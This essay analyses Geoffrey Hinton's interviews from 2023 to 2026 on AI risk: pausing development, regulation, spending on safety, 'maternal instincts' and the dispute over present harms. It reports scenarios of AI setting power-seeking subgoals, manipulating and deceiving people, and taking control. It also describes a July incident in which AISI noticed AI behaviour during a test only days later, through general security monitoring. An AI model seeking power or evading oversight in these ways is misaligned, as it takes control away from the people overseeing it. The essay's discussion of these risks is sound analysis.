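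Hinton's colleague David Duvenaud told Toronto Life how such dependence could come about. Companies and governments would hand one decision after another to machines because the machines decided better, and those that refused would fall behind. People would gradually lose control without any AI seeking power, which is the disputed step in Hinton's argument. They could still pull the plug, as Whittaker suggested, but they would lose too much by doing so.

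The July incident supports both sides. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines, so unplugging worked. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July and nobody noticed until the 28th. AISI said its general security monitoring had picked up the traffic afterwards, and that it had no monitoring for watching the test as it ran.

### Babies and mothers

The CNN transcript garbles Hinton's remaining premise, that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. Ministers and owners are apparent exceptions, because law, money and custom let them direct scientists and engineers who may be cleverer than they are. Hinton has since made clear that he means large gaps in intelligence. In the interview with Zhao he spoke of "much less intelligent things controlling much more intelligent things", and joked that Trump is not much less intelligent than normal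 people.

Narrowing the claim in this way leaves few cases to count. The main case of a large gap in intelligence is between people and other animals, but no animal designed us or chose what we learned, whereas people choose how to train an AI. The small number of examples is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence about a machine whose aims its makers can influence.

Hinton told Toronto Life in 2023 that people had no chance of keeping control of AIs "if they want control", and in 2025 he told Zhao that the real task was to make AI not want it. His model was a baby controlling its mother, the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Evolution made the mother unable to bear the sound of crying and made her care about the child, so he proposed building "maternal instincts" into superintelligent AI. Such an AI would care more about people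 than about itself. It could rewrite its code to stop caring, but it would choose not to, just as most mothers would refuse to have their instincts turned off. If one such AI went wrong, others would have to restrain it.

Gallow's work lends some support to the part about code. A tendency to preserve one's present desires makes a goal hard to change, whether the goal is good or bad. The outcome then depends on getting the goal right the first time, and Hinton offered no method for that. Evolution's results are uneven, since some mothers neglect their children.

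The baby also controls very little. It gets fed and comforted, but its mother decides where it lives and what it eats. Hinton accepts this, and told Zhao that technology executives would dislike a plan in which "we're the babies". He proposes a way for people to be safe after they have lost control. Even a devoted AI might manage them as a parent does, like the parent in his own example who offers a child peas or cauliflower because vegetables are good for the child.

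## What changed from one interview to the next?

Four of Hinton's broadcast interviews appeared within nine days in May 2023, but his answers were not the same in each.

| Interview | Source of danger | Why not stop | Who should act | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, 1 May | A "bad actor" such as Putin lets robots set subgoals | Short-term benefits, and China would get ahead | Government | Thought about how to stop AI going rogue |
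| CNN, 2 May | A smarter AI manipulates people | China would not stop, and checking is hard | Technology companies | None yet, only "a big effort" |
| Bennett on PBS, 5 May | A reasonable goal leads AI to seek power | Benefits in medicine, energy and forecasting | More scientists, working across borders | Roughly equal resources for capability and control |
| Sreenivasan on PBS, 9 May | AI becomes superintelligent and takes control | Too useful for anyone to stop it | Companies on control, governments on labelling fakes | A 50-50 split instead of 99 to 1 |

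### Does the danger need a villain?

The BBC asked Hinton to explain the "bad actors" he had mentioned to the *New York Times*. He described a "nightmare scenario" in which someone like Vladimir Putin let robots create their own subgoals, and the robots decided they needed more power. The next day he agreed with Tapper that people would misuse AI, but his account of AI taking over did not involve a bad actor. By 5 May he was telling Bennett that an AI might seek power even if people gave it "a perfectly reasonable goal".

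The two versions call for different precautions. If the trouble starts with a reckless ruler, governments can concentrate on keeping the technology away from such people, and responsible developers can avoid the danger by not letting AI set subgoals. But if an ordinary goal is enough to start it, a careful company with good intentions could cause the same disaster. The version Hinton gave Bennett better fits what has happened since, because companies now routinely sell agents that set their own subgoals.

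His answers probably differed because the questions did, not because he had changed his mind in four days. The BBC asked about bad actors, so he gave an example with one in it, whereas Bennett asked why an AI would want to manipulate anybody. He still considered bad actors a danger. When Bennett asked whether the problem was the technology or the people behind it, he said it was "the combination", and that some defence departments would like machines that "kill people of a particular kind".

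He was still using both versions in September 2026. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview with the *Atlantic* in which Putin was again his example of someone who might give an AI a harmful goal. But "even if it's not a bad actor", Hinton said, an AI could arrive at subgoals that made it want to get rid of people. He imagined an AI given the job of reducing carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one would conclude that the best way was to remove the people, but a really smart one would realise that whoever set the goal wanted a better world for people to live in. This is more hopeful than anything he told Bennett, because extra intelligence makes the AI in this example safer. But Hinton said the AI would also have to care about human well-being, and that today's systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal they have.

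### Why he did not sign the pause letter

Hinton told Tapper that he hadn't signed the letter because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't", and because it is very hard to verify who is still working on AI. A week later he told Sreenivasan that the letter was "completely unrealistic" because AI would be so useful for reading medical scans, designing solar cells and predicting floods that nobody was going to stop developing it. He conceded that the letter may have been a sensible way to get media attention.

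Hinton had already given the BBC both reasons against a pause, the benefits of the research and competition from China. Daniel (2023), in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, reports that Hinton had also told Reuters a pause was "utterly unrealistic" before PBS broadcast the Sreenivasan interview. In late May he joined the two reasons in one sentence for NPR, telling Allyn that the research would happen in China anyway "because there's so many benefits". They belong to the same argument, because the benefits would keep a competitor going.

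Hinton was objecting to more than the signatories had asked for. Speaking to Tapper, he described the letter as a petition "saying we should stop working on A.I.", and Allyn called it a pause on AI research. Goudarzi (2023) reported that the letter covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. During the six months, hospitals could have kept using AI to read scans, and forecasters could have kept improving their flood models. The benefits are a good reason not to give up AI, but a weak reason to reject a short halt to the largest systems. His point about China is stronger, since a rival could use the six months to gain ground, though he never estimated how much.

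On 30 May he did sign a one-sentence statement, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He could sign it without contradicting himself because it didn't call on anyone to stop anything.

He has since moved part of the way towards the pause letter. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Hinton told ABC Radio in Australia that this was sensible, and that it would be foolish to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to control it (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). But he still does not support stopping AI in general. Later that month he said regulation should work like a car's steering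 wheel and not like its brakes, Ma reports. *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of an October podcast, reports that he repeated that AI will not stop because its benefits are too great. He can hold both views if only superintelligence has to wait, but work on superintelligence may be hard to separate from other AI work when companies use the same general-purpose models for medicine and for building better AI.

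### Who should act?

Hinton told the BBC that he was an expert on the science, not policy, and that it was the government's responsibility to see that AI did not go rogue. The next day Tapper asked whether technology companies had too much money and power at stake to be part of the solution. Hinton replied that they were "most likely to be able to see how to keep this under control". These answers don't conflict, because a government can be responsible for keeping AI under control while companies work out how to do it.

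In his interview with Sreenivasan, Hinton explicitly divided the work between companies and governments. He said company researchers should run "lots of little experiments" on AI as they develop it, because anyone who has written a program knows how quickly a test exposes a wrong idea. He didn't want to leave the problem to philosophers. He wanted governments to deal with fakes, and proposed treating AI-made videos like counterfeit money, with ten years in jail for producing one without a label. He had suggested this to Senator Bernie Sanders, who liked it, but he recognized it might fail because "some politicians would like to lose democracy".

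None of this dealt with Tapper's point about money. The people who best understand a system may also have the most to lose by reporting that they can't control it. Hinton came closer to answering when he spoke to Tapper again on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025), which the transcript dates to 28 December. He now judged the companies one by one. He said OpenAI had moved from safety towards profit and Meta had always been more concerned with profit. He said Anthropic was probably the most concerned with safety, but was also trying to make a profit.

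He also became more definite about government regulation. In May 2023 he told Tapper, "I'm not an expert on how to do regulation." In December 2025 he said that the very least a government could do was make companies test their chatbots for dangers such as encouraging children to kill themselves. He called President Trump's attempt to prevent any regulation "crazy".

By autumn 2026 he wanted outsiders to check the companies' work. Ma reports that he asked for independent evaluators, and in the October podcast he favoured making companies prove that a model is safe before release, as drug makers must. In November he called it absurd to let AI companies regulate themselves, according to 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), a Chinese translation of his interview on PBS's *Firing Line*. This answer has changed more since 2023 than any of his others. He had said that companies would know best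 how to keep control, though never that they should police themselves, and he now seems less willing to rely on them to do it.

### From no remedy to 50-50

When Tapper asked how to solve the problem and what regulation should look like, Hinton had no answer to either question and recommended only "a big effort" to find a solution. At EmTech Digital the next day, he said he wasn't sure there was one. On 5 May he told Bennett that people should put "more or less equal resources" into making AI more powerful and into keeping it under control, and he wrote much the same on Twitter that day. He told Sreenivasan that about 99% of the money was going into development and 1% into the dangers, when it "should be more like 50-50".

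This is the most likely case of a real change within the nine days. Tapper had asked him directly, and "spend as much on safety as on development" takes a few seconds to say, so neither the question nor the short interview explains why he left it out. Still, equal spending would fund the search for a solution, and Hinton didn't claim to have found one. Daniel reports that in his Reuters interview, also on 5 May, Hinton said the answer to climate change was to stop burning carbon, but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

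How the split becomes equal also matters. Suppose the industry spends $99 on development and $1 on safety. Moving $49 from development to safety would cut development by about half and presumably slow it down. Raising safety spending to $99 instead would bring the total to $198. Hinton didn't say which he meant or who would pay, and he gave no source for the 99-to-1 ratio. Any such ratio depends on what counts as safety, since training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both more useful and easier to control.

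On 11 June he made a more concrete proposal, telling the host of CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2023) that the best idea so far was to give AI "strong ethics". People evolved in small warring tribes, he said, but AI did not evolve, so its makers might be able to build it without that aggression. He thought this was better than putting guardrails round a program that had learned to do the wrong thing, because guardrails would require the designers to think of every way it might go wrong. He expected trouble from defence departments, which want robots that kill people.

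Hinton returned to that idea in his later proposal for "maternal instincts", and again in September 2026, when he told ABC Radio that listing the ways AI could cause a disaster missed the point, because the task is to ensure that it never wants to cause one.

### Nuclear war and cooperation with China

Hinton told Tapper, Bennett, Sreenivasan and Zakaria that countries could work together against an AI takeover, as they had against nuclear war, because everyone would lose from one. But he expected much less agreement on election manipulation or robot soldiers, where one country can gain at another's expense.

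His hope for cooperation is hard to reconcile with his reason for rejecting a pause. If China wouldn't stop, and nobody could check, it is unclear why it would keep an agreement on control. One possible answer is that a country would want a good method of controlling its own AI whatever its rivals did, so governments could share such methods without trusting each other. A country that paused alone, however, would fall behind. If the method made AI weaker or slower to build, a country that used it alone would fall behind too.

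The Cold War is a mixed precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to make nuclear war less likely, but they kept building weapons for decades. Neither side doubted what the bombs would do, whereas many experts doubt that AI will try to take over.

His hopes have since become more concrete. In October 2026 he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in a letter calling for a global organisation that would decide how securely companies must contain AI models capable of hacking, and would keep a record of failures (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Such a record could provide a little of the checking he had told Tapper was so hard.

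### The dispute over present harms

Tapper also asked Hinton whether he wished he had done more to support whistleblowers who had warned about AI for years, among them Timnit Gebru. According to Fast Company, Google fired Gebru in 2020 for refusing to withdraw a paper about AI's harms to marginalised groups. Hinton said the whistleblowers' concerns were "rather different" from his, and that it is easier to speak out after leaving a company. He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

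This didn't answer the question. A person can think that takeover is the greater danger and still regret not having supported a colleague.

Meredith Whittaker replied in Fast Company the same week. She had organised Google employees against a military drone contract, and she says the company forced her out in 2019, though Google says she chose to leave. She called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who had shown no solidarity when Gebru and others took real risks much earlier in their careers. She argued that people who stay silent while a company punishes its critics tacitly endorse the punishment.

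She found it "stunning" that anyone would deny that harms to Black people, women, disabled people and people in insecure work were existential. She took the remark to mean that they weren't existential to him, a man with millions of dollars and investments in AI start-ups. She granted that speaking out is easier after leaving, but doubted that it is more effective, because employees who act together can refuse to do the work.

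Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, made a similar complaint. She told the Associated Press that Hinton was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off", as O'Brien reports.

The criticism of his conduct seems largely fair. Hinton was a vice-president at Google and had far more standing than the people who lost their jobs. He objected to the drone contract privately, which gave no visible support to the employees protesting in public.

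Whittaker's account of Hinton's motives is less convincing. O'Brien confirms that Hinton had invested in one AI company, Cohere. But its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, dismissed fears of AI causing extinction as "detached from the reality" of what the models could do, so Hinton's warnings hardly served that investment. Whether the danger is real also doesn't depend on his motives.

Hinton and Whittaker disagreed partly because they used the word "existential" differently. Hinton meant a threat to humanity as a whole, which discrimination is not, however badly it damages people's lives. Whittaker meant a threat to the existence of particular people. Even under Hinton's definition, ranking dangers by their worst outcome ignores how likely they are. Discrimination was already happening in 2023, while an AI takeover was a forecast, so it was reasonable to put present harms first.

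Three days after the CNN interview, Bennett put the criticism to him. "I don't want to distract from those," Hinton replied. He said present harms were very important and people should work on them too, but he only wanted to add another threat. He had already listed fake news, polarisation, job losses and discrimination for Bennett, and said that many other people were talking about them. In June, when Zakaria called such harms "the small problems", Hinton repeated the phrase, then corrected himself. "They're not small problems at all, they're huge problems," he said, but they would not end humanity. This was a better answer than the one he gave Tapper, because it doesn't imply that a harm is minor if it falls short of extinction.

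Hinton may have distracted people from harms such as discrimination, even though he didn't want to. He gave most of his airtime to AI takeover, and someone who saw only the CNN interview would have learned little about discrimination. But work on one danger can help with another. Mandatory testing before release could check for both takeover risks and present harms, and the example he gave Tapper in 2025, of chatbots encouraging suicide, was a present harm.

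Whittaker's best point was her objection that a handful of corporations would decide what AI does and whom it serves. She made it in the same week that Hinton told Tapper these companies were best placed to keep AI under control. His later remarks about profit and self-regulation are closer to her position.

### Short interviews and NPR's edit

Some topics are missing from the shorter interviews because there was less time. Hinton gave Sreenivasan a long answer about his plan to treat fakes like counterfeit money, so the plan's absence from the short CNN interview doesn't show that he hadn't thought of it yet.

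In NPR's report, Allyn's narration describes a narrower danger than Hinton does. In one clip, Hinton warns that AI systems "might get bad motives and take control". Allyn then says Hinton isn't talking about robots invading the White House, but more about "sophisticated disinformation campaigns that could interfere with elections". In such campaigns, people use AI as a tool, but Hinton was describing an AI with its own motives. He had told Sreenivasan that fake news was "not the main thing I'm talking about".

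Allyn may have been summarising something NPR didn't broadcast, and an AI seeking control could use disinformation to get it. But the edit also affects how listeners will understand the next clip, in which Hinton says, "This isn't just a science fiction problem." Having just heard about elections, they will think he means disinformation. He more likely meant an AI takeover, since few people would have thought of election disinformation as science fiction.

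### More worried in 2025

Tapper began the December 2025 interview by asking whether Hinton was more or less worried than before. "I'm probably more worried," Hinton said, because AI had progressed faster than he expected, particularly at reasoning and at deceiving people. He had put no number on the risk in the four interviews of early May 2023. Tapper now quoted his estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI takes over, and Hinton said it was "a very real fear". Hinton has since stressed how rough such numbers are. Wood reports him saying that the experts were going by instinct, and that the honest range was well above 1% and well below 99%.

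He was also less sure that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. He had told the BBC that AI would bring many more benefits than risks in the shorter term. When Tapper asked, without specifying a period, whether the risks outweighed the positives, Hinton answered, "I don't know."

His own plans changed too. In June 2023 he told Zakaria that he was too old to solve new problems and planned to retire. In September 2026, aged 78, he briefed senators on AI at the US Capitol.
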